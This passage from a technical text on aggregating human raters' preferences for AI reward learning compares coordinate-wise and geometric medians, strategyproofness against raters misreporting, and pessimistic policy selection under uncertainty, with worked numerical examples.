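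How the developer breaks such ties also affects the incentives. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the best policy is unique and otherwise use "lexicographic tie-breaking", without defining the order. Suppose there are two features with ranges from 0 to 1, and the raters have the vectors (0.1, 10), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The medians are 0.1 and 0, so the policies (1, 0) and (1, 1) are tied. The developer lists the four corners in the order (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and picks the first tied policy. Honest reports therefore lead to (1, 0), which is worth 0.1 to rater 1. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike the first feature by reporting (−2, 10), the first median becomes −1. The developer then picks (0, 1) over the tied policy (0, 0), and rater 1's utility rises to 10.

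To rule this out, the developer has to break ties separately for each feature, for instance by always sending a feature with a zero median to its lower end. Ordering the feature averages lexicographically has this effect, but ordering a list of policies or responses in general doesn't. Ju (2003), in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings*, studied a closely related problem in which voters choose a set of objects and regard each object as good, bad or neither. Ju determined which rules that use only this classification are strategyproof, given a further condition called null-independence.

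### When features can't move freely

Without the rectangle condition, the median loses its protection even if k is odd and there are no ties. Suppose there are three raters and the only available responses are A, with features (1, 0), and B, with features (0, 1).

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on feature 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on feature 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
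| Weight on feature 1 after rater 1's lie | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the raters are honest, the median vector is (1, 2), which values A at 1 and B at 2, so B wins. If rater 1 instead reports (3, 0.5), the median vector becomes (3, 2) and A wins. Rater 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 1. Rater 2 also gains, but rater 3's utility falls to 0, and average welfare falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Letting the policy randomize between the two responses makes no difference, because the rule puts all its weight on the response with the higher median.

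Both medians are positive before and after the lie, so in a box the rule would set both features high and rater 1 could change nothing. In this example, however, more of one feature means less of the other, so the policy depends on which median is larger. Rater 1 holds the middle weight on feature 1 and can raise that median until it reaches the next rater's weight.

*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* examines how much a voter needs to know about the other votes to lie without risk when preferences are not single-peaked. In the example, rater 1 needs to know nothing. Overstating the weight on feature 1 can only raise that median, which can only help A, rater 1's preferred response. The other two raters have similar options. If all three exaggerate as far as they can, giving the highest possible weight to the feature of their preferred response and the lowest to the other, A wins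 by two votes to one. The rule then becomes a majority vote between the two responses, and the developer can no longer learn anything about the raters' real weights from the fitted vectors.

A developer could rarely count on having a box. The condition concerns averages over prompts, but averaging over a large and varied set of prompts does not remove the trade-offs within each one. Reaching the highest possible average directness together with the highest possible average caution requires, on practically every prompt, a response that is as direct as any available response and also as cautious as any. The box has 2^d corners, where d is the number of features, and the same argument applies to each. With ten features, 1,024 combinations of extremes must be available on practically every prompt. One common type of prompt on which the most direct answer is not the most cautious one is enough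 to violate the condition.

### The choice of axes

The result also depends on which features the developer uses to describe the responses. In the example with A and B, replace the two features by their difference and their sum, so that A has the features (1, 1) and B has (−1, 1). Each rater's utilities stay the same if the weight on the difference is half the gap between the old weights, which gives 0.25, 0.5 and −1 for the three raters. The median is 0.25, so A now wins instead of B, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

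The new description also makes the rule strategyproof. Every mixture of A and B has the same sum, 1, and its difference can be anything from −1 to 1, so the reachable set is a box with one side of length zero. The rule becomes a vote between A and B in which rater 3 is outnumbered and cannot change the result.

A similar change of features works for any reachable set that is a slanted box, such as a parallelogram, because the developer can choose new features along its edges. Changing a feature's units is always harmless because it doesn't change the signs. For a box with sides of positive length, the shape determines the axes, apart from their units and direction. Turning the axes of a square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond, and the condition fails. Three responses that each have their own feature produce a triangle, which no linear change of features can turn into a box.

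Voters who care only about the distance between the outcome and their ideal point don't provide any such natural axes. For them, *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions* (2020) defines median schemes relative to any coordinate system, and the characterisations it collects don't favour any orientation. In the plane, each orientation gives a strategyproof rule, and these rules may choose different points. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* cites a 1984 theorem by Kim and Roush that, in two dimensions, generalized coordinate-wise medians are the only strategyproof, continuous rules that treat all voters alike.

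The raters must not be able to influence the axes, whichever ones the developer uses. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* makes this point for votes on a line, where a voter could otherwise manipulate the axis instead of the median. A developer who learns the features from the raters' own comparisons, as with a shared representation, loses this protection.

### Votes on several issues

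Economists studied the need for a box in work on committees that decide several issues at once. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, let the outcome be any point in a space with several dimensions. Each voter has an ideal point and separable preferences, which means that how the voter ranks two values on one issue doesn't depend on the other issues. The rule must choose any point that all voters agree is ideal. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it splits into a separate strategyproof rule for each issue, based only on the voters' ideals on that issue. Border and Jordan call these separate rules "uncompromising", because a voter whose ideal lies above the chosen point can report any higher value without moving it. The per-feature median is one such rule.

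*Generalized median voter schemes and committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) defines a version of single-peaked preferences for several dimensions and similarly shows that every strategyproof rule that can produce all outcomes is a generalized median voter scheme.

These theorems support the claim that a majority vote on each feature works for raters with linear utilities, because in a box, linear utilities with no zero weights are single-peaked as Barberà and colleagues define it. The theorems don't prove that this vote is the only option for such raters. These raters always want each feature at one end of its range, so a rule that only has to work for them has fewer conditions to meet.

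Border and Jordan also consider quadratic preferences that are not quite separable, so that a voter's best value on one issue shifts a little with the outcome on another. However small they allow this interaction to be, only dictatorship remains strategyproof. They explain why with two voters, where voter 1 decides the first issue and voter 2 decides the second. Suppose voter 1's ideal point is (0, 0), and that voter 1's best value on the first issue falls by 0.1 for every unit by which the second issue rises. Voter 2 wants the outcome to be as close as possible to (1, 1). If voter 2 honestly asks for 1, the outcome is (−0.1, 1), at a squared distance of 1.21. If voter 2 asks for 0.89 instead, voter 1's choice rises slightly and the squared distance falls to about 1.20, so voter 2 gains a little by lying and the rule is not strategyproof.

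A rater may well have preferences of this kind, for example by valuing caution only in responses that are also direct. The standard way to represent such a preference with a weighted sum is to add a feature, here the product of directness and caution. But if directness and caution are each either 0 or 1, a policy that always scores 1 on both must also score 1 on the product, so it can't reach the corner (1, 1, 0). Adding such features makes linear utilities more realistic, but the achievable scores then no longer form a box.

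Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, study feasible sets that are not boxes. They confirm that on a box the same rules remain strategyproof when voters report their best feasible point. Their counterexample is a triangle, in which two non-negative quantities may add up to at most 1. Three voters have the feasible ideal points (5/8, 2/8), (4/8, 2/8) and (2/8, 5/8). A rule that takes the median on the first quantity and the highest report on the second chooses (4/8, 5/8), which is infeasible because it adds up to 9/8.

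A strategyproof rule for such a set has to coordinate the votes on the different quantities. For m quantities that share a fixed budget, suppose each quantity rises to the highest level that at least Q of the n voters want to reach. The outcome is always feasible if mQ > (m − 1)n. With 101 voters and two quantities, a quota of 51 is enough, an ordinary majority. With three quantities the quota is 68, and with ten it is 91. When there are many quantities and few voters, a single voter can block any increase.

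The rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues takes the median of the reward vectors first and then picks the best available policy, so it can't choose an impossible outcome. When the set of achievable outcomes is not a box, the conflict between features again gives raters a reason to lie, as it did for rater 1 in the example with A and B.

There may be better rules for such cases. Barbera, Masso and Neme (2000), in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints*, study voters who choose a set of objects when some combinations are not allowed. They find that the range of strategyproof rules can be much larger when voters' utilities are sums over the objects than for separable preferences in general. Raters with linear reward vectors have such additive utilities. The worst-case limit of 1/k on welfare would still apply to any exactly strategyproof rule that must work without conditions on the policies,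 so a better rule would have to exploit the shape of a particular reachable set.

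## The geometric median as an alternative

The coordinate-wise median decides each feature separately, so its result depends on the axes, and it ignores how strongly raters feel. The geometric median combines whole vectors instead. For the reward vectors θ₁ to θ_k, it is the point g that minimises

‖θ₁ − g‖ + ‖θ₂ − g‖ + … + ‖θ_k − g‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for the length of a vector. With a single feature, this is the ordinary median. With more features, the minimum is unique unless all the vectors lie on one line, as *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (2013) notes, so an even number of raters rarely leaves the result ambiguous.

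The two medians can lead to different policies. For the three raters in the earlier table, the coordinate-wise median gave a policy with directness and caution at 1 and length at 0. The geometric median of their weights is (−0.13, −0.03, −1.50), so its policy sets all three features to 0. This policy has the highest average welfare, about 1.03 above the other. The geometric median depends on how strongly rater 3 dislikes directness. If rater 3's weight on directness were −0.5 instead of −5, the geometric median's weight on directness would be 0.21 instead of −0.13, while the coordinate-wise median's would be 0.3 in both cases.

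The geometric median also works in the case where the majority vote fails, in which three raters hold (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the developer sets every feature high and each rater gets 1 instead of 0. These are advantages if raters answer honestly.

### Raters pulling with equal force

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and Hoang, in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe the geometric median as the outcome of a tug-of-war. Each rater pulls the point g towards their own vector with a force of length 1, however far away that vector is. The point comes to rest where the pulls cancel:

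Σ_i (θ_i − g)/‖θ_i − g‖ = 0.

If g equals one rater's vector, that rater's pull has no direction. Then g is a geometric median exactly when the other raters' pulls add up to a vector no longer than 1.

Suppose three raters judge two features, and

θ₁ = (1, 0.5), θ₂ = (−0.87, −0.4), θ₃ = (0.87, −0.4).

The geometric median is (0.71, −0.19). The unit vectors from that point toward raters 1, 2 and 3 are (0.38, 0.92), (−0.99, −0.13) and (0.61, −0.79), which add up to zero apart from rounding.

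Every pull has the same length, so only its direction matters. If rater 1 moves her report straight away from the median, say from (1, 0.5) to (1.29, 1.19), the median doesn't change. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions*, by Goel and Hann-Caruthers, states this as a corollary of the balance condition. It also holds if she moves towards the median but stops short of it. Doubling her whole vector to (2, 1) does change the median, because it changes the direction from g. Her report then pulls more to the right and moves the median to rater 3's own vector, (0.87, −0.4).

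El-Mhamdi and colleagues also find that, when the other raters' reports are fixed, one rater can reach exactly the points where the others' pulls sum to a vector of length at most 1. The rater can get any of these points by reporting it, but an honest report often fails to get the one the rater likes best.

### Computing it

The balance condition has no general closed-form solution, but it can be rearranged to make g a weighted average of the raters' vectors, where each vector's weight is 1 divided by its distance from g. Since the distances depend on g, the developer starts with a guess for g, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess and repeats. This procedure is called Weiszfeld's algorithm. *RoPoLL* (2026), which uses the geometric median to pool scores from a panel of language-model judges, derives the algorithm this way.

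For the three raters above, if the iteration starts at the mean, (0.33, −0.10), it reaches (0.52, −0.12) after one step and (0.62, −0.13) after two, and it converges to (0.71, −0.19). Each step takes on the order of kd arithmetic operations, which is negligible compared with training a language model.

The procedure breaks down if a guess lands exactly on a rater's vector, because the weight is then infinite. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) avoids this by keeping the distance in the weight at or above a small constant, which slightly changes the quantity being minimised. According to *RoPoLL*, if the vectors do not all lie on one line, a modified version of the algorithm approaches the median at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

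### Axes and units

The geometric median depends only on distances, so it picks the same point when the axes are rotated, whereas the coordinate-wise median can change. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use the vectors (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the coordinate-wise median moves to (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates, while the geometric median stays at (1.21, 1.21).

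This independence is less useful under the rectangle condition, where the box already fixes the axes, than it would be without a box. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the coordinate-wise median's choice changed with the description, but the geometric median is (1.08, 1.18), which favours B under both descriptions.

Changing the units of a feature can change the policy that the geometric median selects from a box, but it never changes the one that the coordinate-wise median selects. Suppose three raters have the weight vectors (0.99, 0), (−0.51, 0.87) and (−0.51, −0.87). The geometric median gives the first feature a weight of about −0.01, so the developer sets it low. If the developer instead measures the second feature in units that are 15% larger, the raters' weights on it grow by 15% and their utilities stay the same. But the geometric median's weight on the first feature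 becomes +0.07, so the developer sets that feature high.

Features in a reward model have no natural units. Features taken from the last layer of a language model have whatever scale training produced. A developer using the geometric median therefore has to choose the scales in advance, and each choice gives some raters' preferences more weight.

### A profitable lie in a box

The rectangle condition protects the coordinate-wise median completely when the vectors are exact, but it doesn't protect the geometric median. Suppose the raters again have vectors (1, 0.5), (−0.87, −0.4) and (0.87, −0.4), and each feature ranges from −1 to 1. If all three answer honestly, the geometric median is (0.71, −0.19), so the developer sets the first feature high and the second low. If rater 1 answers according to (0.1, 1) instead, the median moves to (0.07, 0.10) and the developer sets both features high.

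| | Rater 1 honest | Rater 1 reports (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | (0.71, −0.19) | (0.07, 0.10) |
| Resulting feature average | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Rater 1's true utility | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rater 2's true utility | −0.47 | −1.27 |
| Rater 3's true utility | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Average welfare | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (0.87, −0.4) | (0.1, −0.4) |

The lie triples rater 1's utility and nearly halves average welfare. She gains by accepting a worse result on the first feature, where she agrees with rater 3 and can tolerate a loss. This moves the median left, away from rater 3, whose pull on it becomes more sideways and less downward. Under the coordinate-wise median, a rater cannot trade a loss on one feature for a gain on another.

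A modest lie is enough. Rater 1 can make any point the median by reporting it, as long as the directions from that point to the other two vectors differ by at least 120 degrees, because two unit pulls at such an angle add up to a length of at most 1. These points form a lens around the line between raters 2 and 3, and its top is at a second weight of about 0.10. For example, (0.3, 0.05) is inside the lens, so if she reports it, it becomes the median and she gets the same 1.5.

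Lying can also undo the geometric median's welfare advantage in the example with directness, caution and length. Rater 1, whose vector is (2, −1, 0.5), gets a utility of 0 if everyone is honest. If she instead reports rater 2's vector, (0.3, 0.4, −3), two of the three reports are the same, so the geometric median equals that vector. The developer then sets directness and caution to 1, which raises rater 1's utility to 1 and lowers average welfare by 1.03.

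The geometric median also doesn't help where the box is missing. In the example with A and B, rater 1 prefers A, and if she reports (1.5, 1.2), that vector becomes the median. A then beats B by 1.5 to 1.2, and her utility doubles from 0.5 to 1, just as it did when she manipulated the coordinate-wise median.

### What holds for voters who want a nearby result

El-Mhamdi and colleagues study how much a voter can gain from lying under the geometric median. Unlike raters, each of their voters has a target vector t and wants the result to be as close to it as possible. The paper calls a rule α-strategyproof if, whatever the others report, the distance from t to the result when the voter is honest is at most 1 + α times the distance after the voter's best lie. This measures the gain as a ratio of distances, whereas ε-strategyproofness measures it as a difference in utility.

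Their first theorem shows that in two or more dimensions, the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α. The proof divides the other voters equally among four points, (−X, −1), (−X, 1), (X, −1) and (X, 1), so that they disagree strongly about the first number and only mildly about the second. One extra voter can then move the median about X² times as far along the first number as along the second. An honest voter pulls straight towards their target and wastes force on the second number, where the median barely moves. The voter can bring the median closer to the target by reporting a point nearer the line along which the others are spread out.

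With very many voters, a voter's best lie can bring the result closer to their target by a factor of up to (1 + X²)/(2X), which is about 4 when X is 8 and about 50 when X is 100. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the gain is this large only if the target is in a very precise place. They also warn that lying can reinforce itself, because as voters shift their reports towards the most divisive direction, the reports become even flatter, which gives everyone more reason to do the same.

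The second theorem gives a guarantee for large groups, on three assumptions: the other voters' vectors are independent draws from one distribution, that distribution has a smooth density on an open convex region and a finite average length, and there are at least five dimensions. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives, at the distribution's geometric median, of the average distance to a random voter. It describes how firmly the crowd holds the median in place in each direction. Its skew is

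SKEW(H) = max over unit vectors u of ‖Hu‖/(uᵀHu) − 1.

The theorem shows that the geometric median is asymptotically SKEW(H)-strategyproof. For any small tolerance and any failure probability, once the group is large enough, then except with that probability, lying cannot bring the result closer to any voter's target by a factor greater than 1 + SKEW(H) plus the tolerance. This guarantee holds for all targets and all lies at once, but the theorem doesn't give the required group size.

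If H is the same in all directions, the skew is zero and, in the limit, voters gain nothing by lying. The skew lies between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 and Λ − 1, where Λ is the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For Λ = 4, the skew is between 0.25 and 3. El-Mhamdi and colleagues simulated 500,000 voters drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution, and 5,000 strategic voters who shared a target. The strategic voters gained more as the distribution became more elongated. This agrees with the theorem's message, although the theorem's conditions exclude the two-dimensional case.

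A third theorem covers voters who care about some directions more than others. Such a voter minimises the length of S(g − t), where the matrix S holds the importance of each direction. The developer can respond with the skewed geometric median, which is the geometric median with distances measured after applying a matrix M that the developer chooses. If H_M is the matrix of second derivatives for this rule, then the rule is asymptotically SKEW(S⁻¹H_M S⁻¹)-strategyproof for that voter. The unweighted rule performs worst when the voter cares most about the direction on which voters disagree most.

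El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the reweighted rule becomes asymptotically strategyproof if H_M equals S^(1/2). By their theorem's formula, however, H_M should be proportional to S², as it is in their worked example. Finding a suitable M is difficult in practice because H_M itself depends on M, and they leave open whether such an M always exists and how to compute it. One M also can't suit raters who care about different features.

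A developer can't use any of the three theorems to work out what a rater here can gain by lying, because a rater wants a high return from the policy and doesn't care where the median lies. In the three-rater example, Rater 1's honest report leaves the median 0.75 from her true vector, and the lie that triples her utility moves it farther away, to 1.01. If she wanted the median close to her true vector, her best lie would put it at (0.58, −0.08), which is 0.72 away, and the policy would not change. Even a rule with α equal to zero might therefore leave raters with large gains from lying.

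Adding raters makes it less likely that one of them can gain by lying, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case gain. With a large number of raters k, one rater can usually move the geometric median only by a distance of order 1/k, so a lie can flip a feature only if the median weight on it is already about that close to zero. In that case, flipping a feature that ranges from −1 to 1 is worth twice the rater's weight on it, regardless of k.

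### How close a strategyproof rule can come

Research on facility location measures how much people's total distance from a facility can increase when the planner requires a strategyproof rule. Each person has an ideal location and prefers sites closer to it in straight-line distance. The planner chooses a site based on the locations people report. The geometric median of the ideal locations minimizes total distance by definition. A rule's approximation ratio is the largest possible ratio of its total distance to that minimum.

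For an odd number n of people in the plane, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the coordinate-wise median has a worst-case ratio of √2·√(n² + 1)/(n + 1), and that no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a lower one. The ratio is about 1.12 for three people and approaches √2 (about 1.41) as the group grows. The loss in the three-rater example is much smaller than the worst case. When everyone reports honestly, the coordinate-wise median has a total distance of 2.65, compared with 2.61 for the geometric median.

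The best general bound for d dimensions used to be √d, which is 10 for a hundred features. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝ^d*, replaced it with √(6√3 − 8), just under 1.55, for any number of dimensions.

*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, September 2026 preprint) extends the optimality result to every finite dimension and every group of at least three people. Among deterministic strategyproof rules that ignore who submitted which report, the coordinate-wise median has the lowest worst-case ratio. Using people's identities can help in a small group. With four people in three or more dimensions, counting one designated person's report twice gives a ratio of √2, whereas every coordinate-wise median has a ratio of at least 1.48. Jia shows that this advantage disappears as the group grows.

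The proof uses a theorem about strategyproof rules. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike, picks the common ideal when all reports agree, moves with the reports when they all shift together, and never lets a single report send the result arbitrarily far. Then there is a set of perpendicular axes on which the rule takes a fixed order statistic, such as the median or the second-lowest value, of each coordinate. For three or more people, the geometric median meets all the other conditions but has no such axes, so it can't be strategyproof. The coordinate-wise median's dependence on axes is therefore hard to avoid if the rule is to give voters of this kind no reason to lie.

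A planner can instead pick the axes at random, independently of the reports. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) gives the exact expected ratio of this rule in the plane when an L_p norm combines people's distances from the site. A higher p gives more weight to the people farthest away. As p falls towards 1, which corresponds to total distance, Song's formula tends to 4/π, or about 1.27, compared with 1.41 for fixed axes. The benefit may be smaller with many features, where *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2026) puts the ratio between roughly 1.41 and 1.55.

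Random axes would be a mistake under the rectangle condition, because the rectangle's axes stay fixed. Suppose the raters' weight vectors are (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, 0.5), and the developer takes medians of the sum and the difference of the two weights. The result is (−0.5, 1.5), so the first feature goes low and rater 1 gets 0. If she reports (1.5, 1.5) instead, the result is (0.5, 2.5), so both features go high and she gets 1.

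Other work varies how the planner adds up people's distances. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under L_p-norm Social Cost* (2026) confirms a conjecture by Goel and Hann-Caruthers that the coordinate-wise median's ratio in the plane is 2^(1 − 1/p) when p is at least 2, and shows that it is √2 when p is between 1 and 2. The loss can therefore approach a factor of 2 when the planner cares almost only about the person farthest away.

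For a developer choosing between the two medians, these results are reassuring but indirect, because they concern people who want a point near their own and they measure total distance. Average welfare depends on the mean reward vector, and in a box the policy depends only on signs. A rule can therefore have a small excess in total distance and still have a large welfare gap, as the geometric median can. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recall that neither median is farther from the mean than the square root of the total variance of the raters' vectors. In the three-rater example that limit is 0.95, and the distances are 0.39 for the geometric median and 0.62 for the coordinate-wise one.

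### No guarantee with pessimism

Nobody appears to have published a guarantee that combines the geometric median with pessimism. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorems on incentives and welfare cover only the coordinate-wise median.

Their incentive proof can't be adapted directly to the geometric median. It first shows that no lie helps when the reward vectors are known exactly, then bounds the extra gain that comes from errors in estimating them. With the geometric median, a lie can help even when the vectors are known exactly. In the three-rater example, more comparisons shrink the confidence sets around the raters' vectors until the pessimistic policy is the one computed from the exact vectors, and rater 1's gain settles at 1.0. Her utility can only range from −1.5 to 1.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a bound on the gain for their rule that shrinks as raters give more comparisons,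 but no such bound is possible for the geometric median, even in a box.

A welfare guarantee for honest raters is more plausible, since the geometric median also stays within a known distance of the mean. Proving one would require a bound on how far the geometric median can move when every rater's vector varies within its confidence set. For the coordinate-wise median, we can calculate this one feature at a time, but that doesn't work for the geometric median because each rater's pull on it depends on all the features at once.

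## Choosing a policy for the worst plausible median

The medians so far came from known reward vectors. A developer has only an estimate of each rater's reward vector, with a confidence set around it, and the last two steps of the rule deal with that uncertainty. Kleine Buening and colleagues borrow an approach called pessimism from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from records collected beforehand and can't try anything new.

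### Options that look good by chance

When the records are fixed, an option can look good just because the records barely cover it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain this with a learner who must pick one of several actions using noisy recorded rewards. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best action has a true mean reward of 0.5 and 100 records, and ten other actions each have a true mean of 0 and one record. If the learner picks the action with the highest recorded average, it picks one with a true mean of 0 about 97% of the time, because at least one of the ten single records will almost certainly exceed 0.5.

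Each average is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest one introduces error because it tends to favor an action with a lucky record. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation" because the same data determine both the choice and the error in the estimate.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty Γ(a) from the average of each action a and pick the action with the highest result. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, every average is within Γ(a) of its true mean. With a penalty of three standard errors, the learner in the example picks a worthless action less than 1% of the time.

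To see why this works, write m(a) for the true mean, m̂(a) for the recorded average and â for the chosen action. For any other action a,

m(â) ≥ m̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ m̂(a) − Γ(a) ≥ m(a) − 2Γ(a).

The first inequality holds because a penalised average is never above the true mean, the second because â has the highest penalised average, and the third because m̂(a) is at most Γ(a) below m(a). The learner's choice is therefore at most 2Γ(a) worse than any action a, including the best one. The bound for the best action doesn't include the penalties on worse actions, so it doesn't depend on how thinly the records cover them.

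Jin and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with several steps. They prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on pessimism by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps. Learners that can still experiment often add the same quantity as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, instead of subtracting it.

### Pessimism with human comparisons

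Zhu and colleagues apply the principle to a single rater's comparisons. The pessimistic score of a policy with the feature average z is the lowest utility ⟨θ, z⟩ that any reward vector θ in the confidence set gives it. For an ellipsoid with centre θ̂, matrix Σ and radius f, this minimum has a closed form:

score(z) = ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − f·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The square root is the policy's coverage number, which is smaller the more often the comparisons tested the direction z. The formula ignores the limit B on the length of reward vectors, but applying that limit can only raise the minimum. The same three inequalities as before show that the chosen policy loses at most 2f times the best policy's coverage number.

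Zhu and colleagues also prove that the penalty can be necessary. They construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that is best for the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the rater makes. The loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They simulate this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running each setting 100 times, and find the same pattern.

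A simpler example has three responses: A with features (1, 0), B with (0, 0) and C with (0, 1). The rater's true vector is (0.5, −0.5), so A is best and C is worst. The rater compares A with B many times but C with B only once, and has a 38% chance of picking C in that comparison. If so, the fit pushes the weight on the second feature up as far as the length limit allows, which is about 1.94 if the limit is 2. A greedy developer then chooses C and loses 1 compared with A, no matter how many times the rater has compared A with B.

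The pessimistic score avoids this mistake. With δ = 0.05 and all other constants set to 1, the penalty on C is 2.24 for any n, so C scores −0.30. The penalty on A is about 2.24/√n, so with n = 1,000 comparisons A scores about 0.43 and wins.

Zhu and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee a smaller loss in the worst case over problems where the coverage number of the best policy has a given limit. But a penalty calibrated for the worst case can be far too large. In the earlier example of a rater with 200 comparisons, θ̂ = (1.00, −0.51) and Σ has the diagonal entries 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose each feature average can range from −1 to 1. The policy (1, −1) then has a fitted value of 1.51 and a coverage number of 2.5. If f is 0.19, the radius without the factor 1/γ, the policy scores 1.03. If f is 0.97, the radius with the factor as printed, it scores −0.92. Every other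 policy also scores below zero, except the one with the feature average (0, 0), so the developer would pick that policy and disregard all 200 answers.

### From one rater to the average of several

With several raters, a developer could compute a pessimistic estimate of average welfare. Zhong and colleagues study a family of such rules, which score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable combination of reward vectors from the raters' confidence sets. Their main version measures welfare by the geometric mean of the raters' utilities. It adds a constant to every reward to keep utilities positive, and the choice of constant can change which policy the rule chooses. The version that uses the ordinary average doesn't have this problem, but Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that it can be manipulated.

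For the average, the minimum splits into separate minima, one for each rater:

score(z) = (1/k) Σ_i [⟨θ̂_i, z⟩ − f·√(zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z)].

The penalty is the mean of the raters' individual penalties, so it doesn't shrink as the number of raters, k, grows. It allows for all k estimates being wrong at once in the direction that hurts the policy most. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the average falls in proportion to 1/√k. With 100 equally well-covered raters, the penalty is then roughly ten times larger than it needs to be to cover the uncertainty about average welfare.

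Zhong and colleagues give an upper bound on the welfare that the geometric-mean version loses. The bound multiplies the highest of the raters' coverage numbers for the best policy by a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. The radius comes from a joint fit with r shared directions, like the shared maps discussed earlier, and it improves on separate fits when r² is much smaller than both the number of raters and the number of features. The guarantee compares the chosen policy only with deterministic policies, which always give the same response to the same prompt.

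### The plausible medians of a feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues replace the average with the coordinate-wise median. They consider every way of picking one vector from each rater's confidence set C_i, and collect the resulting medians in a set

𝒞 = {med(θ₁, …, θ_k) : θ_i is in C_i for every i}.

A policy's score is the lowest value of ⟨θ, z⟩ over all θ in 𝒞, and the rule chooses the policy with the highest score. This minimum can't be split into a separate minimum for each rater, as it can for the average, because whether a change in one rater's vector moves the median depends on the other raters' vectors.

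𝒞 has a closed form if the confidence sets are boxes, meaning that rater i's weight on each feature j can lie anywhere from a_ij to b_ij, whatever the weights on the other features. The median never falls when one of its inputs rises, so the lowest plausible median of feature j is the median of the lower ends a_ij, written m_j⁻, and the highest is the median of the upper ends b_ij, written m_j⁺. Every value in between is also possible, because the median moves continuously as all the weights slide together from their lower ends to their upper ends. Since the weights on different features vary independently, 𝒞 is the box whose side for feature j runs from m_j⁻ to m_j⁺.

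Now let each feature average z_j range from −1 to 1, as the rectangle condition allows. If z_j is positive, the worst median for feature j is m_j⁻, and the feature contributes m_j⁻z_j to the score. If z_j is negative, the worst median is m_j⁺, and the contribution is m_j⁺z_j. The highest score results from the following choices:

- z_j = +1 if m_j⁻ is above zero;
- z_j = −1 if m_j⁺ is below zero;
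- z_j = 0 if the interval from m_j⁻ to m_j⁺ has zero inside it.

Suppose three raters have answered honestly, and their intervals for the weight on caution are as follows.

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rater 2 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rater 3 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Median | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The plausible medians run from −0.1 to 0.5. In the worst case, setting caution to +1 scores −0.1, setting it to −1 scores −0.5, and setting it to 0 scores 0, so the rule picks 0. Without pessimism, the developer would take the median of the estimates, 0.2, and set caution to +1. Rater 2 would prefer +1 and could get it by exaggerating.

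With an odd number of raters, the closed form amounts to a vote in which raters can abstain. A rater votes for more of a feature if their whole interval is above zero, votes for less if it is all below zero, and otherwise abstains. To win, a side needs votes from more than half of all raters, including those who abstain. In the example, there is one vote for caution, one against and one abstention, so neither side wins.

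Abstentions can block a choice that nobody opposes. Suppose five raters have the intervals [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6], [−0.1, 0.7], [−0.1, 0.5] and [−0.05, 0.3]. All five estimates are positive, but the last three intervals include 0, so those raters abstain. Only two raters vote for the feature, and the rule sets it to 0. Like the average rule, the median rule guards against errors that all point the same way, although independent errors rarely do.

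On the other hand, the median rule works well even when one rater has answered very few questions. If three raters have the intervals [0.2, 0.6], [0.3, 0.7] and [−2, 2.2], the median of the lower ends is 0.2, so the rule sets the feature to +1. The pessimistic average sets it to 0, because the third rater's wide interval lowers the mean of the lower ends to −0.5.

### What zero means

A policy can have a feature average of 0 by being as cautious as possible on half of the prompts and as bold as possible on the other half. It gets the same score as a policy with the same average that responds moderately to every prompt.

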